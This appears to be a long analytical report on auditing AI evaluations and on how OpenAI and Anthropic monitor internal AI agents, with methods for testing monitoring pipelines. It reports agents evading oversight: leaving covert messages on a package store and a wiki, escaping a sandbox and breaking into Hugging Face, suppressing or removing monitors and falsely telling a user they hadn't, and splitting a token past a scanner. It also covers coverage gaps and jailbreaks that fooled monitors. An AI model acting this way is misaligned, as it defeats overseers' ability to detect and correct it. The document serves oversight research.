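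Kirgis and colleagues have the most trouble with the objection that reading long transcripts also requires AI judges, which can be wrong and would need evaluating too. Another objection is that reading is expensive, and the money could pay for more test runs. They answer that finding one kind of behaviour in a transcript is much easier than completing a task of thousands of steps, and they expect close reading of a few logs to be worth more than extra runs. They recommend comparing the judge's labels with human labels on transcripts not used to write the judge's instructions. For rare and serious events, such as a deleted database, they advise evaluators to focus on not missing cases, because people can easily check the few that the judge flags.

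Liu's audit adds the condition that the log must show who performed each action. Otherwise, even a careful reader of HAL's records would be studying the grader's actions as well as the agent's. Evaluators can also use logs to check that an evaluation worked as intended before they trust its scores. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) does this for a run of 40 cybersecurity challenges.

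### Faults in the audits

Audits can themselves go wrong. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded what went wrong in their own audit of five safety benchmarks, which they ran on two small open models. They edited the questions and checked whether the scores changed. Changing a question's layout shouldn't affect the score, but on many benchmarks reversing its meaning should.

In the clearest failure, none of the layout edits for two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and BBQ, reached the model. The team had updated one copy of the code that builds the prompt, but the scoring program used another copy in a different file. Such an audit would find that layout has no effect, whether or not it does. A check missed the problem because it examined the updated copy, where only 0.2% and 1.8% of the edits changed nothing.

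Li and colleagues group their failures into five classes:

| Failure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Edits without effect | The scoring program used the original question |
| Unreadable answers | The code could read only 44% of one model's answers and marked the rest wrong |
| Wrong scoring method | The code marked the stereotyped sentence in each pair as correct, so a score of 0.99 looked like fairness but meant strong bias |
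| Wrong error margins | The code resampled original and edited questions separately, although they belong in pairs |
| Misread metric | On BBQ, a fair model shouldn't react when an edit changes a person's demographic group, but the metric treats the lack of a reaction as a weakness |

The evidence for the error margins is the weakest because the team has no direct comparison of the same results before and after the repair.

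A bug entered the audit of ToxiGen, a benchmark in which models judge whether a statement is toxic, during the repairs. The new code compared how likely the model was to answer "toxic" or "non-toxic", but it requested probabilities for only the 50 most likely tokens. Usually neither answer was among them, so the code treated both as impossible and chose the more common category. It did this for both original and edited questions, so the measured effect of layout and wording was exactly zero. The team noticed the bug only when it looked at the probabilities behind the scores. The code now requests the probabilities of the two answers directly.

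After the repairs, seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark had a different verdict. Li and colleagues still didn't treat any of the ten results as confirmed, because they had not yet implemented two of the six checks that confirmation required. They recommend that auditors publish a history of every fault, including the wrong number it produced, how much the repair changed that number, and whether an earlier repair had caused the fault. They also recommend a regression test for each repair.

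### No general error rate

These audits can't show what share of published AI scores is wrong, because nobody chose the benchmarks at random. Liu chose two leaderboards that publish enough data to check. Berriche and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because its structured answers make faults easier to see. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Pro after finding problems in its predecessor, and Li and colleagues listed only failures they had encountered themselves. The effect sizes are selective too, since researchers naturally lead with the largest errors they find.

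The bias could go either way, as with Bajaj's collection of incidents. An easily audited benchmark may have more known faults than others only because people can look for them, or it may have fewer real faults because its developers are unusually careful. Liu expects that undiscovered errors outnumber the known ones, since other leaderboards combine similar components and outsiders rarely recalculate their scores. This is a reasonable inference from how the software works, but estimating an error rate would require recalculating a random sample of published scores from their original records.

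Many teams don't publish the information such a study would need. *Rollout Cards*, which Liu cites, proposes a reporting standard for agent research. It examined 50 code repositories and found none that reported failed or skipped runs.

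## What do AI developers' published safety counts cover?

Liu could audit HAL because its transcripts were public. Developers run AI agents inside their own companies for programming and research, and keep most of the transcripts private. Outsiders who want to know how often these agents misbehave depend on the totals that developers choose to publish.

According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), only OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have published anything about how they monitor internal AI agents. For every other developer, the count is missing, which does not mean that nothing happened. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites press reports that AI systems from Google and Meta hacked other companies in 2026.

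### OpenAI's figures from March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. After a session ends, a monitor built on the model GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the agent's reasoning and tool calls and sends suspicious cases to people. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported that over five months the monitor read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system. It raised no alerts at the highest severity, and it flagged every case that employees had reported on their own. OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that the rest came mainly from custom or local setups.

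"Tens of millions" could mean 10 million to 100 million, so 1,000 alerts correspond to between 0.001% and 0.01% of sessions. Pistillo and colleagues give the same range for the share of sessions that OpenAI escalated for review. This is a flag rate, so it doesn't measure how often agents misbehaved.

The 99.9% figure describes coverage at the time of the announcement. OpenAI said that it "now" monitored that share, so coverage may have been lower at the start of the five months. The remaining 0.1% probably matters little to the total unless agents behave very differently in those sessions. Suppose OpenAI monitored 50 million sessions and left another 50,000 unmonitored. The monitored sessions produced one alert per 50,000, so at the same rate the unmonitored ones would have added one alert. Even if custom setups were 100 times as likely to trigger an alert, they would have added only 100,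 though a serious violation could be among them.

The choice of which activity to include in the total matters more. OpenAI's percentage covers coding agents that employees use and leaves out much of what its models do in training and evaluations. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had historically focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". It did monitor many of its large training runs, but an agent in an unmonitored evaluation could break any rule without changing either the 1,000 or the 99.9%.

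OpenAI's later description of its coverage was also less precise. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that, before the incident, the company monitored "a significant majority of internal coding agent usage". Most readers would take that phrase to mean well below the 99.9% given in March, although the two are consistent. The two statements may use different units. A company can monitor nearly all its traffic while missing many small projects that each produce little of it.

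### What employees notice

GovAI argues that a monitor flagging everything employees report means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. The following invented example shows how far the share of reported misbehaviour a monitor flags can be from the share of all misbehaviour it flags.

| | Obvious violations | Subtle violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurred | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 20 | 10 | 30 |
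| Reported by employees | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Reported by employees and flagged | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The monitor flags all 12 reported cases, but it catches only 30 of the 60 actual cases, a recall of 50%. The overlap between the cases two detectors catch can help estimate how many both missed, but not if the same cases are easy for both to detect. The result would also be stronger with 300 employee-reported cases than with three.

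An OpenAI employee who works on this monitoring has responded to a related objection, that the company hadn't shown how the monitor performs against attacks designed to evade it. He said a model would first have to think up such an attack, and the monitor should detect the planning because OpenAI's models currently reason in text it can read. He also called testing the monitor against stronger attacks a high priority.

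The Hugging Face incident gives this reply some support, because OpenAI found that the agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about deceiving the software that graded them. But the reply applies only to sessions that the monitor reads, and only to misbehaviour that involves planning. An agent that deletes the wrong files because it misunderstood a request may never write anything suspicious.

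A monitor that is the same model as the agent may also share the agent's blind spots or its willingness to hide something. OpenAI still relies mainly on its most powerful models as monitors, partly because the misbehaviour it sees most is an excessive focus on completing the task. It also has other monitors, including older models, read each session, which should help most where the older models fail in different ways. But models from one company may have been trained on similar data, which could lead them to make the same mistakes. Five monitors that each miss 20% of violations would together miss only 0.03% (0.2^5) if their mistakes were independent, but could miss close to 20% if their mistakes largely overlap.

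### Anthropic's flags and the filters behind them

Anthropic has published more about the volume of its monitoring, and Pistillo and colleagues have compiled figures from several of its reports. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total. Further software filters the flagged transcripts, an AI model summarises them, and people read about 50 a week. Human reviewers therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts and at most one in a million of all transcripts.

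These fractions cover only dedicated safety review. The engineers who gave the agents their tasks also read some of the work and may notice a problem that no reviewer sees. A low share may also be fine, because if real violations are rare, a good filter should discard nearly everything. How well the filter works depends on whether the 50 it keeps include those violations.

Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are artificial transcripts containing the kind of harmful action an untrustworthy agent might take. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often they get through the later filters and reach a person.

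Suppose the monitors flag 90% of synthetic attacks, and agents carry out 20 real attacks in one week (both numbers are invented). If the monitors do equally well on real attacks, they add 18 flags to about 100,000 others. A perfect filter would put all 18 among the 50 flags that people read, while a random filter would have less than a 1% chance of including even one. The published figure would be 90% with either filter, but people would see 90% of the real attacks with the first and almost certainly none with the second.

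The real filter is surely better than random, but Anthropic has conceded that it doesn't know how much the filter loses. In its August 2026 risk report, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, the company says it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Apollo Research has tested automatic reviewers at both companies by inserting faults into real transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers who follow them.

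Anthropic's totals also cover only its "most-used internal platform". METR, an outside organisation, found similar gaps in a pilot assessment it carried out from inside Anthropic, summarised in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The monitoring didn't cover traffic from outside Claude Code, and it missed all calls made by subagents. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls in a session and each of its four subagents makes another 100. A company that counts sessions would record this one as covered, although its monitor had captured only 100 of the 500 calls.

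METR also found that basic jailbreaks, texts written to make a model ignore its instructions, reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors even when the monitors were warned about the attack. A high flag rate on ordinary synthetic attacks would therefore be weak evidence that the monitors would catch an agent that put such a text into its own transcript. Anthropic may have fixed parts of the system since METR examined it, but METR's October 2026 review of the August risk report still mentions "simple ways to disable monitoring", which Pistillo and colleagues say Anthropic acknowledges.

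### The figures that GovAI wants

GovAI asks companies to publish four figures, listed in the table with the nearest thing that each company has disclosed.

| Figure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of model output monitored, for each type of deployment | 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Totals for the most-used internal platform |
| Share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | Only the overlap with employees' reports | Only the share that monitors flag |
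| Share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | No published test of reviewers | No published test of reviewers |
| Time between an attack and its detection | A goal of 30 minutes for notifying staff, and times for some incidents | Review nearly always within a week |

GovAI's fifth recommendation is that synthetic attacks resemble real ones. The second and third figures are meaningful only if they do. If the artificial transcripts are cruder than what a capable agent would do, even a complete set of figures will be too optimistic.

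Multiplying the first three figures gives an end-to-end detection rate. If 95% of output were monitored, 60% of attacks in monitored output reached a reviewer, and reviewers escalated 80% of those, the company would catch 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 46%, of all attacks. This assumes attacks are equally common in monitored and unmonitored output. Outsiders who know only the first figure can't tell whether the company catches 46% of attacks or 5%.

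*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* slightly overstates the problem when it says that developers don't disclose what fraction of internal agent activity they monitor, because OpenAI disclosed this for coding. But a single number for coding can't replace a breakdown by type of activity. If a company monitors 99.9% of its coding agents and none of its evaluations, the overall average depends on how many evaluations it runs and doesn't show that they are unmonitored.

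The delay matters because an agent can go on acting until someone stops it. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a surge could overwhelm the reviewers. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and people could process only 50 transcripts a week, the backlog would take 100 weeks to clear. However, Anthropic's monitors already raise 100,000 flags a week without creating such a backlog, because the filters discard most of them. Reviewers would face 5,000 cases only if that many got through the filters, and a company in an emergency could assign more staff or stop all the agents at once. A surge could also go unnoticed on a dashboard of reviewed cases, because if the filter passes on about 50 transcripts no matter how many arrive, the number reviewed stays flat.

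### Four warnings before a break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and were looking for its solutions. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal store of software packages. As early as May, agents in training runs had begun leaving each other messages in Artifactory and had used a flaw in it to reach the internet.

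OpenAI's staff saw signs of this four times:

| Date | What they saw | What they concluded | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | One internal team knew, but the wider significance wasn't understood | The sightings didn't trigger an early response |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | An ExploitGym run was using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network | On-call staff advised that the run needn't stop |
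| 5 July | An alert after Artifactory had failed | Someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | They took it offline, closed known routes and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | The activity came from ExploitGym | They began stopping the runs, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Monitoring software raised the last three alerts, and people investigated each one. The chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's reasoning, weren't running on these evaluations, but ordinary security tools were. OpenAI therefore had some record of the events, but lost track of them at the stage where people decide what a signal means and who needs to know.

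The alert of 27 June is the clearest case. The responders correctly identified the message board and the way into the network, but judged that the evaluation could continue. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. The earlier behaviour may have looked like part of the test, because an evaluation in which models are supposed to attack software produces alarming network traffic even when it goes well.

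The responders' findings didn't reach everyone who needed them. OpenAI reports that the leaders running the incident response on 5 July didn't know about the message board or what it meant that agents were communicating. They treated the outage as a security breach and repaired the routes they knew about. Replacing Artifactory also erased the board. On 8 July, the day after evaluations resumed, agents were back on the internet and had started a new board by writing messages in folder names.

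The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and on 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At that point, a count of "outside companies that our agents have broken into" would still have been zero. It could rise only after 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them were credentials it had already replaced.

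A dashboard built on the alerts would have shown one network scan, one compromised server and one case of unusual account activity. Each entry would have been accurate, but a reader would have had no reason to connect them. OpenAI concludes that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. Adding a category such as "agents communicating without permission" would have helped only if the people who saw the message board in May had known to use it.

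The last alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later, at 17:37. During that delay, agents gained full control of one of the machines running Artifactory and created an administrator account.

OpenAI's March count didn't cover this incident. The first known case of an agent writing a file into Artifactory dates from 20 April, after OpenAI published the count, and the agents were in training runs and evaluations rather than the coding sessions that the count covered. The incident therefore doesn't refute OpenAI's figures, but anyone who read "none at the highest severity" as a statement about all of OpenAI's agents was applying it to activity the company hadn't measured.

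It also shows how unevenly such events can be spread. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A team that monitored only the other 700 tasks would have covered 78% of the test but 7% of the tasks discussed on the board.

### Would the production safeguards have caught it?

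OpenAI says the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the activity. It supports this claim with three kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

The weakest claim is OpenAI's statement that its classifiers for blocking dangerous cybersecurity requests would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym replies as unsafe. ExploitGym asks models to write exploits, so a classifier that blocks exploits would also flag an agent doing what the test required. OpenAI had switched such protections off for that reason. Flags on every run wouldn't have helped responders identify which agents had left the test environment.

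The second safeguard, auto-review, has another model check an agent's riskier tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments on only some of the sessions, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This is more relevant because a blocked action can't do harm, though a blocked agent may look for a way around the block.

OpenAI's strongest claim is that the chain-of-thought monitoring system it had by late August would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Replaying a past incident is a fair test of whether a monitor can recognise that kind of behaviour, but it is an easy one if the developers have already studied the incident. For its investigation, OpenAI had improved the monitor's recall on the behaviours involved "using the hindsight of our investigation", and it doesn't say how much the deployed system had benefited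 from the same work. An alert also helps only if people act on it. The alert of 27 June reached people two weeks before the breach, and they let the run continue.

OpenAI's remedies address both problems. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring during all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tool use. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to stop every run of a given evaluation at once and has promised clearer rules on who must be told about an incident.

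Later, in September, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. According to OpenAI's timings, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, far more quickly than in the summer, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run went on for another two and a half hours. That is five times the 30-minute limit, although the limit applies only to the most severe alerts and this one may not have been rated that severe.

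### Traces on public websites

Agents that reach the internet can leave records that their developer doesn't control. In September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had secretly used a German wiki as a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks. Wikis normally keep a history of edits, so outsiders can count the agents' messages without OpenAI's logs. Pistillo and colleagues list this incident and also cite Transluce, a research organisation that found early signs of rogue agents and attempted hacking on another website, urlquery.net.

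Outside counts are valuable because they don't pass through the developer's pipeline, but they also have gaps. An edit is counted only if someone recognises that it came from an agent, and a count from one wiki doesn't include messages elsewhere. OpenAI's March measurement covered neither the wiki case nor the Artifactory board. An outside count can be added to the developer's total only after checking that the two don't include the same events, and neither provides the number of sessions needed to turn the sum into a rate.

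### Agents that turned off the monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring. The agents were doing ordinary engineering work inside the company, which is much closer to the activity the March figures covered. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes two cases. In one, an agent suppressed a monitor's alerts, so the monitor kept recording its findings but no person received them. In the other, an agent removed the monitor from software it was working on and then told the user that it hadn't.

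In the first case, a query of the monitor's stored findings would have returned the right number, but a count of alerts delivered to staff would have returned zero. Comparing the two totals would have exposed the fault, provided the agent couldn't change both. In the second case, there were no findings to compare because the software that replaced the original had no monitor.

OpenAI had also seen several cases in which an agent launched a new workload with monitoring turned off. The original agent was still monitored, but the workload it launched was not. Monitoring was required, but OpenAI acknowledged "a gap in how we enforce monitoring requirements" on workloads that agents launch. If 1,000 monitored agents each launched one unmonitored agent, a company that counted only the agents its staff started would report 100% coverage, although only 50% of all the agents were monitored.

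Help Net Security adds that neither of the two main cases was rated P0, the highest severity and the only rating that immediately pages OpenAI's security team. A count of P0 alerts would therefore have stayed at zero while agents were disabling the alarms. The rating may be defensible if the damage was small, but the meaning of "none at the highest severity" depends on how a company defines that level, so a published count needs to be accompanied by the definition of each level.

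OpenAI says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation for why the agents did this. It plans to test whether the models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have a specific tendency to avoid it. The reason affects what any count misses. If agents remove monitors by mistake, the unmonitored sessions may resemble the rest. But if they remove monitors when they are about to do something forbidden, even 99.9% coverage could miss most violations.

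In response, OpenAI updated auto-review, which it requires for all internal use of its coding agent Codex, to detect and block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a written argument that monitoring is adequate for every category of workload, and to fail closed by automatically terminating any workload that falls short. Little is known about how well these measures work. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI still described its monitoring in November as covering "most" deployment settings. That could mean 60% or 99%, so outsiders can't use it to tell whether coverage is improving.

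### Alerts that customers can count

Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can receive safety alerts about their own agents, but coverage depends on which interface their software uses, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*. For the models included, the system monitors requests made through the Responses API but not those made through the Chat Completions API, where other safety checks still apply.

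A customer who uses only Chat Completions will therefore receive no alerts from this system, no matter how its agents behave. Suppose a company gets 20 alerts a month and then moves half of its traffic from the Responses API to Chat Completions. If nothing else changes, the count falls to about 10, and a manager could easily attribute the drop to an improved prompt.

OpenAI can stop a conversation automatically only if the customer's software preserves the conversation's context in one of three ways. Other Responses API requests can produce an alert, but the conversation continues, so a count of stopped conversations excludes them. When the system blocks a request before the reply begins, the customer's software receives status 403 and an error code. If the reply has already begun, the error arrives as part of the stream, so a dashboard that counts only 403 responses misses it.

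An alert flags an agent's actions for review and doesn't establish that the agent broke an instruction. Each alert has a field called `request_paused`, but "true" means only that OpenAI registered a block, not that the agent stopped. Because the monitoring runs alongside the agent, a harmful action may already be complete. OpenAI warns that the alerts "do not provide a complete audit history" and tells customers to check their own records of what each agent did.

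## How can a team test that a metric would register an event?

Outsiders largely have to trust OpenAI's and Anthropic's counts, but a team that runs its own metric can test it by causing an event and checking whether the number rises. The quickest tests run one piece of code by itself and take about a second. The most thorough tests send a harmless violation through the live system or replay a real incident.

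Take a team that counts the requests its AI agents send to outside servers without permission. (This example and its numbers are invented.)

### Testing the parts

A unit test runs a small piece of code and checks the result:

```
test "an unauthorised request raises the counter":
    before = unauthorised_requests.value
    fetch_page("http://outside.example", permitted = false)
    assert unauthorised_requests.value == before + 1
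```

The test passes only if the last line is true. The team then knows that its page-fetching tool counts a forbidden request, but not whether agents use that tool for all their requests or whether the count reaches the database. Programmers also often replace the logging software in unit tests with a stand-in that accepts any event name, including names that the real allow-list would drop.

A unit test should start from the code where the event occurs. A test of gptme's ledger-writing function alone could have passed while the ledger stayed empty, because the fault was in other code that never called the function.

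A rule test checks the last stage of the pipeline, where counter readings trigger alerts. The team makes up some readings, and a program such as Prometheus's `promtool` works out whether an alert would fire. Made-up readings, however, reflect their author's assumptions. An alert for any increase fires on the readings 0, 0, 1 and 1, but a real Prometheus counter may first appear at 1 and show no increase. Someone who doesn't know this won't think to test it, so copying the pattern of readings from the live database is safer.

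Both tests can pass while the metric is broken. If the code increments `unauthorised_requests` and the alert reads `unauthorized_requests`, each half works with its own test data, but the alert never fires.

### An alert that always fires

A heartbeat alert, also called a dead man's switch, fires constantly because its condition is always true (in Prometheus, the expression `vector(1)`). A separate service receives the alert every few minutes and contacts an engineer if it stops arriving.

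Regular test alarms could have helped FirstEnergy on the day of the 2003 blackout. Its alarm program stalled soon after 14:14, and the IT staff didn't find out until 15:42. If the program had been processing a test alarm every five minutes, and a separate computer had warned the staff after ten minutes without one, they would probably have known by about 14:30. They would also have known at 15:08 that restarting the server hadn't fixed the problem, because a stalled program would have sent no test alarms.

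A heartbeat alert shows that the software is evaluating rules and that its notifications arrive. It doesn't involve the violation counter, so it keeps firing even if someone renames that counter or an agent's machine stops sending records.

The team can cover more of the pipeline by having each machine write a heartbeat record once a minute. Each machine then writes 1,440 records per day, and if 1,411 of them reach the database, the delivery rate is about 98%. This figure applies only to small records sent at regular intervals, so it doesn't measure losses of long transcripts or of records sent in sudden bursts.

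### Injecting an event step by step

A team can test the whole path from event to metric by injecting a test event. For example, it could set up its own web server, leave the server's address off the list of permitted addresses, and have an agent request a page from it. The request breaks the rule as a real violation would, but it reaches only the team's own machine. Before the agent sends the request, the team writes down which number should rise, by how much and by when.

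Each test event needs a mark so that the team can find it again. A random code in the web address, such as `/k7f3q`, works at every stage that keeps the address. The team stores the code in a private register, along with when and where it sent the event. The word "test" would be a poor mark because it might lead a monitor based on a language model to classify the request as harmless.

The team then sends events from every place where real ones can arise. Here it sends four from each of five places:

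| Sent from | Sent | Stored | Flagged by the monitor | In the final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal session | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cloud session | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Desktop app | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Subagent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Script written by an agent | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The count rose by 8 instead of 20, and checking each stage shows where to look for the faults. The monitor flagged the desktop events, so a later stage dropped them, perhaps a query that leaves out their service name. The events from subagents and scripts never reached storage, so there may be no code that records them. The web server's log should confirm that all 20 requests arrived, because a request that never left the agent would look like a fault in the pipeline.

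Eight out of 20 is 40%, but this is the end-to-end detection rate only if real violations are spread evenly over the five places. If 75% of real violations came from terminal and cloud sessions, the metric would count 75%. The team can't get each place's share from its dashboard, because the dashboard has never shown a violation from the other three places.

Sending test events at different times of day can reveal further losses. Suppose the team calculates each day's total at midnight, and records from cloud sessions take two hours to arrive. A violation at 23:00 reaches the database at 01:00 with the previous day's date, and no daily total will include it unless someone recalculates that day. A test event sent at noon would still be counted, so the team needs to test at different hours and record when each event reaches each stage.

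The team should subtract the injected events from the published total only in the last step, so that they follow the same path as real events until then. It identifies them by matching codes against the register. Ignoring everything labelled "test" would be simpler, but an agent that learned the label could attach it to a real violation to keep it from being counted. The dashboard can show both the violation count and the test result, for example "3 violations; 19 of 20 injected events counted".

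If reviewers don't know which cases are artificial, injecting events also measures how often they confirm a violation, which is one of the full-pipeline figures GovAI wants companies to publish. But if a team has two real alerts a month and injects 20, 91% of its alerts are fake, and reviewers may stop taking alerts seriously. For severe alerts, someone on duty must be able to identify an injected event quickly, or the test could shut down an important training run.

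### How much a perfect result proves

Suppose the team repairs the faults, injects another 20 events and finds all of them in the count. The true detection rate could still be below 100%. If each event has a chance p of being counted, independently of the others, the chance of counting all n is p^n. The lower bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

If a pipeline registers all 20 test events, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 86%. A pipeline with a lower detection rate would register all 20 less than 5% of the time.

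| Injected events, all counted | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A single success rules out very little. A single failure among 20 lowers the bound from 86% to 78%.

The formula assumes independent trials. Twenty copies of one event, sent from one machine within a minute, will probably all arrive or all get lost, so they are closer to one trial than to 20. The bound also applies only to events like the injected ones. Counting twenty plain requests to a web server is weak evidence that the metric would count a request that an agent has disguised. A new release or a changed filter can break the pipeline the day after a test, so a few injections every day are more useful than 59 once a year.

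### Fifty planted failures

A perfect result doesn't show that an AI agent looked up its answers. The chip maker Infineon uses agents to find values in manufacturers' datasheets for components. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, August 2026) reports that one model gave correct values without opening the datasheet. A setting meant to keep its answers in a fixed format had stopped it from calling tools, so it answered anyway and invented the source text. These answers passed the usual check, which compares the agent's value with the datasheet. A person discovered the problem by reading the log of tool calls.

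Ye and Lin then wrote two rules to detect such cases from the log. One flags a correct answer if the agent never navigated the datasheet. The other flags a correct answer if the agent navigated the datasheet but never used the search or table tools that could have confirmed the value. For each of 25 questions, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 once without the navigation tools and once without the confirming tools, supplying a correct value each time. The rules caught all 50 of these planted failures and all 53 that two other models completed. They flagged none of 207 ordinary runs.

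The formula gives a lower bound of 94% on recall when the rules catch 50 out of 50 failures. But Ye and Lin warn that the recall is "by construction". They created each failure by removing the tools whose absence the rules look for, so only a bug could have made the rules miss one, and the result shows about as much as a unit test would.

They also tried a harder case, in which the tools still worked but returned either nothing or text from another component's datasheet. In 100 runs, the agents gave only eight answers. All were wrong, and six accurately reported what the wrong datasheet said. The rules can't catch an agent like this because it has used all the required tools.

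If no flags appear in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 1.4% for the 207 clean runs. But these runs repeat the same 25 questions, so they may not be independent. Ye and Lin calculate a bound of 4.0% if each of the 74 combinations of question and model counts as one trial, and about 11% if each question does.

The live service also runs different rules from the ones in the test. It lacks the rule about confirming tools, and it has two rules that the study didn't evaluate. One searches the datasheet for the text the agent quoted, but it raises a flag only if the search fails with an error, not if the quotation is missing. None of the 14 live jobs that could have raised a flag did so, but because of this flaw, the lack of flags isn't evidence that the agent invented no quotations. Running one job with an invented quotation through the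 live service would have shown that the rule doesn't flag them.

### Breaking the pipeline on purpose

A team can test whether it would notice a breakdown by using fault injection, in which an engineer deliberately breaks one stage and checks whether anything reports it. Error handlers normally run only when something goes wrong, so without this test their bugs can stay hidden for years.

The earlier example of a monitor that returned 0 for every unreadable reply shows how this works. If an engineer changes ten of the model's replies from "85" to "Score: 85", the dashboard shows ten harmless transcripts when it should show ten unscored ones. As with injected events, the team should decide beforehand what it expects to see:

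| Deliberate fault | What the team should see |
|---|---|
| Log server unreachable for ten minutes | Records that arrive late, or a count of lost ones |
| Monitor's model replies in a new format | More unscored transcripts |
| One tool renamed | The missing calls under "other" |
| Monitor stopped | An alert, and "no data" instead of 0 |

Stopping a live monitor leaves agents unwatched, so the team should test a copy of the system first, then pause any risky agents before testing the live one. The copy can't entirely replace the live test because the two may have different settings, such as an allow-list that someone updated in only one of them.

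Mutation testing checks whether a team's tests would catch broken logging. An engineer or a program deletes the line that records an event, then runs all the tests. If they still pass, they would also miss an accidental deletion of that line. Suppose the team's code has 12 logging calls, and deleting them one at a time makes a test fail in only five cases. No test detects the removal of the other seven. The same method can check whether tests catch changes to settings, such as removing a name from an allow-list or raising a monitor's threshold from 70 to 90.

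Some deletions do no harm because another line records the same event, so a person has to review the deletions that go undetected. Mutation also can't detect a missing logging call, and gptme's summarising code had no call to delete. Injecting an event would have found the fault, since the team only had to produce a long output and look for a new line in the ledger.

### Replaying an incident

Injected events are only as realistic as the team can make them, whereas a replay uses a real incident. The team can feed the stored records to its current monitor, or put the agent back in the same situation and let it act again. Stored records are the same every time, but the agent in them can't react when the monitor intervenes. In a fresh run the agent can react, but may not misbehave again.

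OpenAI used new runs to test safeguards for a model that works on a task for hours or days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company had paused internal access to the model after several incidents. In one, a scanner detected an authentication token, a code that works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program was running. The scanner checked for a complete token, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole session.

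To test its new safeguards, OpenAI re-ran a "small set" of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It didn't publish the number of runs, catches or misses, so nobody else can calculate a detection rate. It also doesn't say how it found the misses, and finding them requires checking unflagged records. OpenAI acknowledges that the model might not repeat the same behaviour in every run.

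The severity rating is debatable for at least one of the misses. The model ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on that part of the system. The command timed out and did nothing, so a rating based on the damage done would be low, but the monitor still missed an attempt that could have destroyed other work.

The second replay used recorded activity from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, covers tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. Business Today reported that OpenAI ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours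 before they breached Hugging Face.

The 30 minutes may depend partly on when the monitor read the records. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI uses a reviewing model for its most advanced training runs and its internal coding agents. The model reads an agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work. If evaluations follow the same schedule, an agent could escape early in a four-hour turn and its work could go unread for hours. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for these activities. If checks were exactly 30 minutes apart, the average wait for the next one would be 15 minutes.

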